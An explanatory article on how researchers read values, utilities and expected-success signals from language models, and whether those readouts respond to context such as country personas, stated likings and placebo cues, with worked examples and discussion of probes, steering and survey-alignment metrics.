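# Whether values read from language models respond to information in the prompt

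## What is read from the model, and what counts as context

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for any text, how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. Chatbots are language models trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Their output favours some things over others, and researchers have built several methods to quantify these tendencies. They use the results to compare models with human populations, to predict what a model will choose, and to study how its choices arise.

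A readout is the number or probability distribution that a method for measuring a model's values takes from the model and treats as its value for something. How much a person would pay for an umbrella depends on whether it is raining. A readout should likewise change when the prompt, the text that the model receives, supplies relevant information. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether readouts do change in this way.

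### Three things called value

Researchers use the word "value" for three quantities. A *survey value* is a model's distribution over the answer options of a question about values. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) takes its questions from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire that asks, for example, how important family is in the respondent's life. If a model gives "very important" a probability of 0.7, "rather important" 0.2, and the other two options 0.1 between them, those four probabilities are its survey value for family. People's answers also form a distribution, so a researcher can compare the model's distribution with that of Egyptians or Germans.

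A *utility* is a score for an option, fitted so that differences between scores predict which option the model chooses. Only the differences matter, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. To fit utilities, the researcher has the model choose between two options, repeats this for many pairs, and finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven recent models in four domains (religions, animals, countries and policies). The scores predicted choices held out of the fitting with a mean accuracy of 94.4%, and the worst of the 28 fits reached 88.9%. A single ranking therefore describes these choices well, but this doesn't show what inside the model produces that ranking. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) applied the same procedure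 to tasks, with the model choosing which of two it would complete.

The remaining sense comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. There, the value of a situation is the total reward the program can expect from that point on, with later rewards counting for less. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, apply this idea to language models, defining value as the likelihood that the model's current strategy will achieve its goals. Earlier work had found related quantities inside models. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B simple reward-learning problems in the prompt and found internal signals that closely match temporal-difference errors, the corrections by which a learner updates its estimate of future reward.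 The model had been trained only to predict the next token. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "value probe" trained to predict, from a model's internal states while it is still writing, whether the model will earn the final reward.

A model's expected success at a task can differ from its preference for that task. A model might nearly always choose writing a poem over filling in a spreadsheet, yet be far more likely to get the spreadsheet right. Jiang and colleagues found a difference of this kind after training models to prefer a particular word. Their readout of expected success rose on that word when it appeared in the assistant's own reply, but they saw no such rise when it appeared in the user's list of options. Raising the readout on the listed word also did not make the model pick it more often. They conclude that the readout reflects the model's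 confidence in how its reply is going, and that the appeal of the word itself is separate.

### From prompt to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains this design by following a single token through the network. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that software splits the prompt into. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs, plus information about its position. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and then a small network adds what it computes from that token's vector alone.

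Each step adds to the vector, so the vector is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Its contents at a given layer and token are the activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

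Attention makes activations depend on context. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of "bank", which enters the network as the same vector in a text about loans and in a text about rivers. If "water", "mud" and "fish" have come before it, attention adds information from those words and moves the vector towards the sense of a riverbank. A token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones, so context can affect a reading only if it comes before the point where the activations are read. Gilg and colleagues place their instruction ahead of the task and read the activations at the marker that closes the user's message, where they can depend on everything in the message.

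Almost any added sentence will therefore alter the activations of all the text that follows, so a finding has to describe how they changed. One can think of a vector of several thousand numbers as a point in a space with that many dimensions. According to a widely held hypothesis, models encode many properties as directions in this space. Beckmann and Queloz use "furriness" as an example. The further the point lies along the furriness direction, the more strongly the model represents the text as involving something furry. A sentence about the weather may move the point a long way without moving it along the direction a researcher is studying.

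### Linear probes and steering

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, fitted to predict some quantity. If the activations are x₁ to x_d, the prediction is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

where the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The weights themselves form a vector, so the probe measures how far the activations lie along one particular direction. To fit it, the researcher needs examples for which the quantity is already known, such as tasks with utilities, and looks for the weights that make the squared errors of prediction as small as possible. With thousands of weights to adjust, a probe can reproduce accidents of the examples. The usual remedy is ridge regression, which *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) defines as the same fit with a penalty on the squared size of the weights, the constant b excepted.

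A probe is tested on held-out data, examples not used to fit it. Gilg and colleagues divided 6,000 tasks into 4,000 for fitting the weights, 1,000 for setting the strength of the penalty and 1,000 for the test. They call the resulting weights the preference vector. For yes-or-no properties, a probe can sort examples into two classes instead of predicting a score. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted such a probe on 90% of a set of questions to separate factual from non-factual answers, and kept 10% for the test. Jiang and colleagues found their direction, the value axis, without fitting weights. They averaged a model's activations just after a success and subtracted the average from just before it.

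Probing became popular through studies of grammar. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, date its heyday to 2016–2019, when researchers tested whether they could recover properties such as syntactic category or sentence length from a layer's activations, and very often found that they could. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that probes can recover a good deal of information even from networks with random weights, so an accuracy figure means little without a baseline. His larger objection is that the probe is trained separately from the model, so a high score on held-out data shows that the activations correlate with the property, but the model may not use it.

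In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), linear probes distinguished prompts about pain from prompts about pleasure without error, starting from the first layers. The model has done little computation by that depth, so the probes may be detecting little more than which words the prompt contains.

A low score is ambiguous too, because the information may be present in a form that no weighted sum can recover, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes. A probe may also predict well while placing large weight on a direction that has almost no effect on what the model does, which *Pretty Linear Liars* calls "dead weight". Testing whether a direction has any effect requires an intervention.

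Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs, to see whether its behaviour changes. Beckmann and Queloz recount a well-known case in which researchers amplified a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction in Claude 3 Sonnet. When asked about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge.

### Two practices called probing

A readout can come from the model's output or from its activations, and researchers call both "probing". Shen and colleagues compare three "value probing" methods that all use the output: the probability of the answer's letter, the probability of the whole answer, and a count of the answers in generated text. *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems* (Tang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also uses the word, in a study of how models rank values. For Belinkov, probing means training a separate classifier on a model's internal representations.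 The phrase "linear probe" refers to probing in Belinkov's sense, so a study that "probes a model's values" may not use a linear probe.

Answer probabilities and probe readings are computed in similar ways. To produce answer probabilities, the model takes weighted sums of its last activations, one for each token in the vocabulary, using weights fixed in training. A probe adds another weighted sum, using weights fitted by the researcher, and can be applied at an earlier layer or an earlier word. Answer probabilities exist only where the model has been asked a question, and they also reflect its answering habits, such as a tendency to choose option A. A probe can score a task that merely appears in the prompt, but it must first be fitted to utilities, and Gilg and colleagues derived these from the model's choices, so their probe still depends on its output. Full answer probabilities are unavailable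 for many commercial models, and researchers can read activations only if they can run the model themselves.

The source of a readout does not determine which sense of "value" it measures. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) obtains preferences from output alone. The model must answer with a single token, and the differences between the logits of the permitted answers fully determine its ranking. Jiang and colleagues measured expected success from both output and activations. They asked a model a hundred times whether its answer to a mathematics problem was correct, then compared the share of "yes" replies with the position of its activations along the value axis.

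### What the tests put in the prompt

Context, in these tests, is information that the researcher adds to the prompt while the item being valued stays the same. The change in the readout that results is its context responsiveness. The tests have supplied six kinds of context:

- **A country.** The model receives a persona from Egypt before the question about the importance of family.
- **A stated liking.** "You adore cheese."
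- **A persona.** "You are a mathematician to your core."
- **Feedback on a task.** The user answers each attempt at rewriting a paragraph with +1 or -1.
- **A fact that changes consequences.** The prompt attaches pain or pleasure to a decision.
- **A long conversation.** Several exchanges about machine consciousness come before the question "Do you experience qualia?", that is, subjective conscious experiences.

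The contexts differ in how much they rely on what the model learned in training. "You adore cheese" names both the subject and the attitude, and it shares a word with a task about cheese. The name of a country contains nothing about family, so any link has to come from training. A bare +1 has no subject matter. Some facts are informative only to a model that has learned their significance. Jiang and colleagues tested a model whose training documents described a fictitious company, Wood Labs, as an evaluator of AI systems, so a mention of the company indicated that a test was under way. The long conversations used by Lampinen and colleagues state no preference. The readouts in that work also concern whether an answer is factual or, in one experiment, ethical, so the work is related to preference but does not test it directly.

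In the simplest test, a researcher shows the model a task about cheese, takes the activations at the end of the message and applies the linear probe to get a score. She then repeats this with "You adore cheese" placed before the task. The task's wording and the probe's weights are the same in both runs. If the model now picks cheese tasks more often but the score has not changed, the probe has missed a change in preference. If the score has risen, the added sentence caused the rise, though it could have done so in more than one way.

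## What a change in the readout would show

Suppose a model gives the same answer about the importance of family whether the prompt describes a respondent from Egypt, one from Germany, or nobody in particular. Shen and colleagues argue that this would cast doubt on whether the model understands the question, because its answers may reflect only statistical patterns. For example, "very important" may be the most common way to finish a sentence about family in writing. A model that had learned only this would give the phrase a high probability whichever respondent the prompt described.

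Shen and colleagues use an extreme case to show that a perfectly stable method can convey nothing about the model. A method that gives equal probability to every option would always assign 0.25 to each of four answers, even if the question were reworded or the options relabelled. They therefore also want a survey value to change with relevant context and to predict how the model rates actions. If the survey value for family is high, for example, the model should favour rescheduling a meeting that clashes with a child's graduation.

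If a readout responds to information in the prompt, it should change in the way that added information justifies and stay the same when the added information is irrelevant. A test can count errors of both kinds. Change alone is not enough, because a method that returned random numbers would give a new answer to every prompt and be as uninformative as one that always gave the same answer.

Although an unresponsive readout is a reason for doubt, a responsive one would not remove that doubt. A model could learn from text that Egyptians often describe family as very important, and adjust its answer when the prompt mentions Egypt. That adjustment would also come from statistical patterns.

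### Why a readout might stay the same

Some values should not change in response to information in the prompt. A woman who cares deeply about her family does not care less after hearing the name of a country. If someone asks her to answer as a typical German would, she may choose a different option, but that answer describes Germans rather than her own values. The prompts that Shen and colleagues used could be asking for either kind of answer, because they name a country but also instruct the model to pick the option that best matches "your beliefs". A model that kept giving its own answer would look unresponsive, even though that is a sensible way to interpret the instruction.

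Current models seem unlikely to have values as settled as hers. Tang and colleagues found that models' rankings of values are unstable and that presenting scenarios was the most effective way to persuade them. Still, settled values could explain any single readout that does not change.

Estimates are another matter, because they should change when the facts do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that desiring something and judging it good are different states, though either one disposes a person to do whatever she believes likely to bring the thing about. A constant desire can therefore lead to different actions as beliefs change. Take someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Staying dry is worth 10 to her, getting wet is worth 0, and carrying the umbrella costs her 2. With the umbrella she can count on 8. Without it she can expect 10 multiplied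 by the chance that it stays dry:

- If the chance of rain is 10%, going without is worth 9, so she leaves the umbrella at home.
- If the chance of rain is 80%, going without is worth 2, so she takes it.

The forecast reversed her choice without changing how much she values staying dry. It should therefore change a readout of how favourable the umbrella is, but not a readout of how much she values staying dry.

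A missing response is therefore a fault only in some readouts. Jiang and colleagues measure expected success, which is purely an estimate, so their readout would be wrong if it stayed the same after a run of failed attempts. The survey question about family involves almost no estimation. Utilities for tasks probably involve some, since a model might choose a task partly because it is likely to do it well.

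A readout can also stay the same for more mundane reasons. The model may know too little about the country, or the added sentence may not have affected how it processed the question. If "very important" already has a probability of 0.99, no persona can raise it much. The method may also be too coarse to detect a change. Shen and colleagues point out that when a researcher samples five answers at a common setting, an option with a probability of 10% has an 81% chance of never appearing, so a count of the answers would usually not show that an option had risen from almost nothing to 10%.

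If the model's choices have not changed either, the researcher can ask the model directly what Egyptians tend to say about family. A correct answer would show that the model has the knowledge but did not apply it to the survey question.

### Which part of a change counts

When a readout does change, part of the change may have nothing to do with the item being valued. Write s(t,c) for the score of item t in context c. It can be split into three parts:

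s(t,c) = a(t) + b(c) + g(t,c)

Here a(t) is what the item contributes in every context, and b(c) is what the context adds equally to all items. The remainder, g(t,c), is the context-by-item effect, the part of a change that differs between items. The invented scores below illustrate the difference between a shared shift and a context-by-item effect.

| Context | Cheese task | Maths task | Cheese minus maths |
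|---|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Prompt that produces only a shared shift | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Prompt that produces a context-by-item effect | 3 | 2.5 | +0.5 |

In the middle row, both scores have risen by 1, so the maths task still leads by 1. In the bottom row, the cheese task has risen by 2 and the maths task by only 0.5, so the cheese task now leads. The cheese score minus the maths score has gone from −1 to +0.5, an effect of 1.5.

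Only g bears on whether the model's preferences have changed, because utilities predict choices through their differences. Subtracting one score from the other gives

s(cheese,c) − s(maths,c) = a(cheese) − a(maths) + g(cheese,c) − g(maths,c)

and b(c) has dropped out.

A linear probe's scores can easily all shift together by accident. If a prompt moves the activations of every task by the same vector, it adds the same amount to every score, equal to the probe's weighted sum of that vector. A cheerful tone or the mere presence of an instruction might do this. Something similar can happen in surveys, where a persona might make the model answer "very important" to every question.

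A researcher who measured only the cheese task would see a rise of 2 but could not tell how much of it was shared with other tasks. The test needs other tasks for comparison, including some that the prompt does not mention. The division between b and g is a matter of convention. One can take the average rise, 1.25, as the shared shift, which leaves +0.75 for cheese and −0.75 for maths. Or one can take the maths task's rise of 0.5 as the shared shift, which leaves 1.5 for cheese. The difference between the two tasks changes by 1.5 either way.

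A shared shift may occasionally be genuine. A character who finds everything tedious might value every task less, but choices between two tasks could not reveal this. Adding the option to do neither would, because boredom would lower the value of both tasks relative to doing nothing. The boredom would then appear as a context-by-item effect. Similarly, bad news may rightly lower the expected success of everything the model tries next, but any gloomy text might also lower the readout. To tell these apart, the researcher needs to include an attempt that the news does not concern.

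### Rival explanations of a responsive readout

A context-by-item effect is still weak evidence of valuing, because several different processes could produce one. If "You adore cheese" raises the scores of cheese tasks relative to maths tasks, the cause might simply be that the word "cheese" appears in both the prompt and those tasks.

*Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) showed how strongly such associations affect what models write. Given "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o continued with "school bus driver". When the prompt said that the man liked koalas, his favourite food was eucalyptus leaves. The researchers wrote 109 prompts of this kind and paired each with a control that left out the stray concept. They counted how often the continuation was closer in meaning to that concept than the control's continuation was. Without this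 influence, the figure would be about 50%. Across 13 GPT and Llama models from 2024 or earlier, it ranged from 61% to 86%, depending on the model and the measure of similarity. In the Llama models, training to follow instructions generally made the effect stronger. Many of the prompts state a liking, as "You adore cheese" does, so word association is a serious alternative explanation for the results of any test built on stated likings.

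Replacing "adore" with "hate" in "You adore cheese" tests whether the readout reflects evaluation or word association. Word association predicts that the values of cheese tasks will rise in both cases, whereas a readout that reflects evaluation should fall in the second. How strongly a result favours one explanation depends on how much more probable it is under that explanation than under the other. Suppose a rise after "You adore cheese" has a probability of 0.95 if the readout reflects evaluation and 0.9 if it reflects word association. Observing the rise multiplies the odds in favour of evaluation by 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, which barely changes them. If a fall after "You hate cheese" has a probability of 0.9 under evaluation and 0.1 under word association, observing it multiplies the odds by nine.

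Both processes may also contribute to the same score. For example, the cheese task might gain 1.5 relative to the maths task after "adore" and lose 0.5 after "hate". The average of the two changes, +0.5, would estimate the effect of mentioning cheese at all, and half the difference between them, 1.0, would estimate the effect of the attitude. This assumes that the two words express opposite attitudes of equal strength.

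Even if a probe's score reverses cleanly when the prompt changes, the probe could be responding to a description rather than an evaluation. In Gilg and colleagues' example, representing an ice cream as cold is descriptive, and representing it as good is evaluative. Their tests change the prompt but keep the task fixed, so the content of the task cannot by itself explain a new score. But they acknowledge that the context as a whole changes, and a probe might respond to a description of that context, such as "a text in which a person who hates cheese receives a cheese task".

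To find out how much description can explain, Gilg and colleagues fitted a text-encoder baseline. This probe predicts the same utilities from the output of a separate model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which converts a text into a vector representing its content. If the baseline's scores change in the same way, the text alone can explain the change. The comparison is imperfect in both directions. They point out that the baseline may pick up some evaluative structure because it learns from utilities. An encoder may also miss descriptive features that the larger model represents, and then the larger model's probe would predict the utilities better than the baseline without measuring evaluation.

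Compliance is another possible explanation for a change in the readout. "You adore cheese" is part of the user's message and can work as a request to behave accordingly, so the readout may reflect which task would satisfy that request. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lends this explanation some plausibility. It reports that the directions for values expressed with and without a value prompt overlap only partly, and that the part specific to prompted values strengthens compliance with instructions, even in translation.

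The model may also be keeping a record of what a character likes, as a reader of a novel does. Such a record could be accurate, and could reverse correctly when "adore" is replaced with "hate", without affecting any choice until the model has to write what the character does next.

The remaining explanation is that the readout comes from what Gilg and colleagues call an evaluative representation, an internal state that encodes how favourable something is to the model in its current context and influences its choices. They set three conditions for such a representation. The readout must predict what the model prefers across tasks and contexts, the readout for a task must change when the model's evaluation of that task changes, and steering along the direction must change what the model chooses.

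All five explanations predict that "You adore cheese" raises the cheese task relative to the maths task. The table shows what each predicts for three other manipulations.

| Explanation | Cheese score after "You hate cheese" | Cheese score after "Anna adores cheese" | Effect of adding the direction to the cheese task's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word association | Rises | Rises | The topic becomes more prominent, which may affect choice |
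| Descriptive features of the context | Falls, if the features include the attitude | Rises, unless they include whose attitude it is | None, unless choice depends on those features |
| Compliance with an instruction | Falls | Little change | The model follows its prompt more closely, even if that means choosing maths |
| Record of what a character likes | Falls | Rises, if the probe picks up any character's likes | The model describes the character as keener on cheese |
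| Evaluation that guides choice | Falls | Little change | The model chooses the cheese task more often |

No single column separates all five. Descriptive features have the loosest predictions, because a sufficiently detailed description can include the attitude, the person who holds it and the task that person would pick. Such a description has no effect on the choice itself, so telling it apart from evaluation depends heavily on steering.

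### Mentioned, attributed and governing values

A value can be present in a model's processing because the text mentions it, because the text attributes it to someone, or because it governs what the model chooses. A probe can detect any of these, and which one it detects depends largely on what it was fitted to predict.

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, built probes for mentions of ten values: patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest. For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about it and 400 unrelated ones, and a model then explained each sentence in a short paragraph. GPT-4o scored every word in these paragraphs from 0 to 6 for how much it brought the value to mind in context. In a passage on patriotism, "patriotism" received 6, "nation" 4 and "blind" 2. The probes learned to predict these scores from a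 model's activations.

The probes also respond to values that a text implies without naming. In six open models, they gave higher scores to stories and pieces of reasoning that involved their own value than to those that involved another. One story that the curiosity probe should detect describes children who find a diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it, and never uses the word "curiosity". But the scale measures how strongly a passage evokes a value, whether the passage praises or condemns it, so a high score for patriotism does not indicate that the model favours it.

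A direction fitted to mentions of a value can still influence choice. When Zhang and colleagues steered models with a probe's direction, the models more often judged that an event involved the value and more often picked the option that expressed it. This analysis covered only cases where the model's answer was not already lopsided. Steering had no clear effect on judgements about abstract descriptions of a value, where the models' answers were almost all firmly yes or firmly no. Perhaps steering with an equality direction makes equality more prominent in the model's processing, and the egalitarian option then becomes the natural continuation, as the school bus did for the man who liked yellow. An effect on choice is therefore necessary for a governing value but not sufficient, which is why Gilg and colleagues combine steering with their other two conditions.

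A prompt can attribute a value to someone other than the model. A model that reads "Anna adores cheese" needs this information to continue Anna's story, whatever the model itself would choose. Playing a character may have a larger effect than reading about one, judging by Lampinen and colleagues' results with a factuality probe. They gave a model a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one affirming that it was conscious and the other denying it. The probe's classification of the answers flipped back and forth as the model took each side. The shift was much smaller after a science-fiction story in which a model of the same name became conscious. Lampinen and colleagues think that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing, and they are reluctant to call this a change in belief. If preferences work in the same way, "You adore cheese" should change a readout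 more than "Anna adores cheese" does, even when both describe what a character likes.

Under a persona prompt, attributed and governing values can coincide. When the model plays Anna, her liking for cheese helps determine which task it picks. Gilg and colleagues point out that the preferences a model displays may belong to the persona it has adopted, and they treat the Assistant as its default persona. On this view, a record of what the current character likes may be the evaluation that guides choice, and it would be a mistake to look for further preferences that belong to the model apart from any character. The two explanations could still be distinguished using a character whom the model describes but doesn't play. If the preference vector scored cheese tasks higher because Anna likes cheese, while the model kept choosing maths for itself, the vector would be recording her tastes.

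## Survey values when the prompt names a country

Shen and colleagues took 206 questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which more than 129,000 people answered. The subjects range from trust and migration to religion and politics. The researchers put the questions, in English, to ten open models trained to follow instructions: four from the Qwen2.5 family, three from Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and one each from Mistral, Falcon and Bloomz. The models have between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters, and all date from 2024 or earlier.

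### Three readouts from one question

Take the question about family, with four options labelled A to D. The token readout uses the logits of those four letters at the point where the answer should begin, and applies the softmax to them alone:

p_token = softmax(l_A, l_B, l_C, l_D)

The readout excludes anything else the model might have written there. If the four letters together have a probability of only 5%, because the model usually opens with a sentence of explanation, the readout still adds up to 1.

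The sequence readout uses the whole answer, such as "A. Very important". The answer's perplexity (PPL) is the inverse of the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, so a likely answer has a low perplexity. Shen and colleagues invert the perplexities and scale them to add up to 1:

p_seq(i) = (1/PPL_i) / (1/PPL_1 + … + 1/PPL_N)

For the text readout, the model answers ten times, with each token drawn at random according to the model's own probabilities. The readout is the share of answers that chose option i:

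p_text(i) = n_i / 10

A reply that contains no valid option counts as an equal fraction of an answer for every option.

The geometric mean makes the sequence readout flatter than the token readout. Suppose there are two options, each four tokens long, and the model gives their letters probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which are the token readout. Once the letter is fixed, the model only has to copy the rest of the option from the prompt, so the other three tokens have probabilities near 1. The geometric means are then about 0.97 and 0.56, which normalize to a sequence readout of 0.63 and 0.37.

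### How far format alone moves the answers

Before adding any country, Shen and colleagues changed features of the prompt that were irrelevant to the question. They used three prompt styles: a plain instruction, the same instruction with the model's reply already begun ("Certainly! I would select option"), and a version with a solved example about which animal lives in the water. They also reversed the letters, so that "Very important" became D, and replaced them with other labels such as 0 to 3. They measured how often the most probable answer changed (the mismatch rate) and how far the whole distribution of answers moved (the Jensen–Shannon distance).

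The answers changed a great deal, though less in the larger models. The published paper also tests a correction that the preprint lacks. It rotates the options through all the letters, estimates how strongly the model favours each letter regardless of content, and removes that tendency. These are the mismatch rates between prompt styles for the token readout:

| Model (instruction-trained) | Before correction | After correction |
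|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, treats an answer letter with a space in front of it as a separate token from the bare letter. Some models put most of their probability on the version with the space. The choice of which version to count could change more than half the answers, so Shen and colleagues counted both.

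They judge the sequence readout the most robust of the three. Part of that advantage may come from how distance is calculated, because flat distributions lie close together even when their top answers differ. Flattening would therefore reduce the Jensen–Shannon distance more reliably than the mismatch rate. Across prompt styles, the sequence readout had the smallest distances in every model but a lower mismatch rate only in Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral.

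Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, compared such shifts with the differences between real countries. They asked five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. The standard deviation between countries was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for the option's text instead of its number, often moved the models' answers by more than that. Format effects this large could easily hide a country effect of realistic size.

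The answer options can create or remove a ranking. When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare saving lives in different countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favoured some countries over others. When they added one, it chose "No preference" for every pair.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports a more reassuring result. Scores for how well models match human opinion remained highly correlated when the prompt changed. The two findings are compatible because a new format can change most of a model's answers and still leave the model closer to, say, American than Egyptian opinion.

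### The country test

Shen and colleagues chose six countries from different cultural groups: the United States, Germany, Czechia, China, Mexico and Egypt. The test then runs as follows:

1. The model answers each question without a country, in three prompt styles and three option formats, which makes nine versions.
2. The researchers add a persona from one of the countries and repeat the nine versions. With six countries, each question needs 54 of these prompts.
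3. They average over the formats, so that the quirks of any one of them count for less.
4. They measure how far the model's distribution lies from that of the country's survey respondents, with and without the persona.

The distance in the last step is the earth mover's distance, or EMD. Imagine each distribution as earth piled on the options, which stand in a row one step apart. The EMD is the least work that turns one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by the number of steps it travels. Moving 0.2 from "very important" to "rather important" costs 0.2, and moving it to "not at all important" costs 0.6. With N options, the distance can't exceed N − 1, the cost of carrying everything from one end to the other. The alignment between the model's distribution p and the human distribution q is therefore

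a(p,q) = 1 − EMD(p,q) / (N − 1)

which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for opposite extremes. The improvement that the paper reports is the EMD without the persona minus the EMD with it, averaged over the six countries. Such an average could conceal a gain for Egypt alongside a loss for Germany.

Of the thirty combinations of model and readout, only the text readout of Llama 3.2 3B did not move closer to the human answers. In most models, the token readout improved the most. The text readout moved little in Falcon, Mistral and some larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B. Shen and colleagues conclude that the persona changes the model's underlying behaviour but that the generated text does not capture the change.

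The gap could also arise because the token readout measures how the model would divide its answers if it had to begin with one of the letters. If the model usually begins some other way, the persona could change that division substantially with little effect on what the model writes. Chance in the sampling is an unlikely cause, since ten draws in each of nine formats give ninety answers per question and country.

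It is hard to tell from these results whether the country changed the answers more than the format did, because the paper measures format effects by mismatch rate and Jensen–Shannon distance but country effects by EMD. The paper notes that the models most sensitive to format were not necessarily the most responsive to country.

### What a rise in alignment can miss

A model can move closer to a country's answers without using knowledge of the country, though Shen and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. In an invented example, 40% of people in country X choose the first of four options, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth. In country Y the proportions are reversed. Without a persona, the model puts all its probability on the first option.

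When the options are ordered, the EMD is the sum of the gaps between the two distributions' running totals. The running totals are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 for country X and 1, 1 and 1 for the model. The gaps are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the EMD is 1 and the alignment is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. If a persona makes the model give each option a probability of 0.25, whichever country the persona names, the gaps become 0.15, 0.2 and 0.15. The EMD then falls to 0.5 and the alignment rises to 0.83.

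| Model's answers | Alignment with country X | Alignment with country Y |
|---|---|---|
| All on the first option | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Uniform | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The model's alignment with both countries has improved, although their opinions are opposite and its answers contain no information about either. Answers based on accurate information about a country can still score lower than the uniform answers. If the model always chose the first option because it was the most common answer in country X, its alignment would be only 0.67.

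People in a survey population usually disagree, so anything that spreads out a model's answers may raise alignment. The persona might do this by making the model less certain. With the text readout, it might also produce more replies without a valid option. These replies count equally towards every option, which flattens the distribution.

The study has no control that would detect this. Its comparison prompt contains no persona, and no condition uses the wrong country or an irrelevant personal detail. Averaging over formats removes the effects of particular wordings, but not an effect that every persona would have. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) has a more suitable comparison, a generic prompt that tells the model to answer as a human respondent from no particular country. Both this prompt and one that names a country tell the model to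 play a person, so that instruction can't explain a difference between their results.

The six countries would also allow a stricter test without any new prompts. The researchers could score the answers given under each country's persona against the respondents of the other five. Write a(X,Y) for the alignment between the answers given as country X and the respondents of country Y. Then

D = a(X,X) + a(Y,Y) − a(X,Y) − a(Y,X)

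is positive only if the answers fit the named country better than the names' being exchanged would. In the example, every term is 0.83 and D is 0. A model that reproduced both populations exactly would score 1 against the right country and 0.67 against the wrong one, so D would be 0.67.

### Placebo cues and wrong countries

A year before Shen and colleagues published, *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2024) directly tested the effect of irrelevant details. Some prompts described a person by culturally relevant facts, such as region, and others by facts such as a house number or a favourite programming language. The second kind served as a placebo, like the inert pill used in a drug trial to measure how much of the improvement comes from taking any pill. The study gave both kinds of prompt to Llama 3, Mistral v0.2, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, on two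 datasets chosen as culturally sensitive and two chosen as neutral.

The answers of every model except GPT-4 varied significantly with both cultural cues, such as a country, and neutral cues, such as a house number, on both culturally sensitive and neutral datasets. A change after "Egypt" is therefore little evidence by itself that a model is responding to culture if its answers also change after a house number. However, the neutral datasets were an imperfect control because a fair number of their questions were culturally sensitive.

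The size of a change may also be the wrong thing to compare, because it doesn't show whether the changes follow a pattern. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) found that some placebo details moved GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings of texts further than demographic details did. But the demographic shifts were more systematic, while the placebo shifts showed no notable pattern across particular attributes.

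*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) examined the pattern across 30 countries, using 42 questions from the European Social Survey. Silicon sampling means using language models in place of survey respondents. Wang described 685 real respondents from each country to Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and had the models answer for them. For each question, Wang then correlated the model's 30 country averages with the 30 human averages. This measure avoids the problem in the worked example, because a shift shared by all countries leaves a correlation unchanged, and a model that gave the same uniform answers for every country would have no differences to correlate.

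With only gender, age and birth year in the prompt, the median correlation for Qwen was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and the name alone also gave 0.52. In the name-only condition, prompts for different countries differ only in the name, so this is good evidence that the name activates associations specific to the country.

Wang also replaced the country in respondents' descriptions with a wrong one and left the other details unchanged. On questions where higher numbers mean more of the thing asked about, the answers' median correlation with the respondents' real countries was 0.34 with the wrong country name, 0.40 with no name, and 0.56 with the right one. The wrong name made the answers worse than no name did, which a placebo effect common to all names would not explain. However, the answers fitted the named country hardly any better than the real one. The other details,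 such as education and household, still reflected where the person lived, which may have limited the false name's effect.

Naming the country sometimes made the answers worse. Some questions use a reversed scale, with 1 for strong agreement and 5 for strong disagreement, but most of Wang's prompts gave the numbers without labels. Qwen's answers on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish ranked the countries roughly in reverse order, with a correlation of −0.82. Of the 11 questions with negative correlations, 10 had reversed scales.

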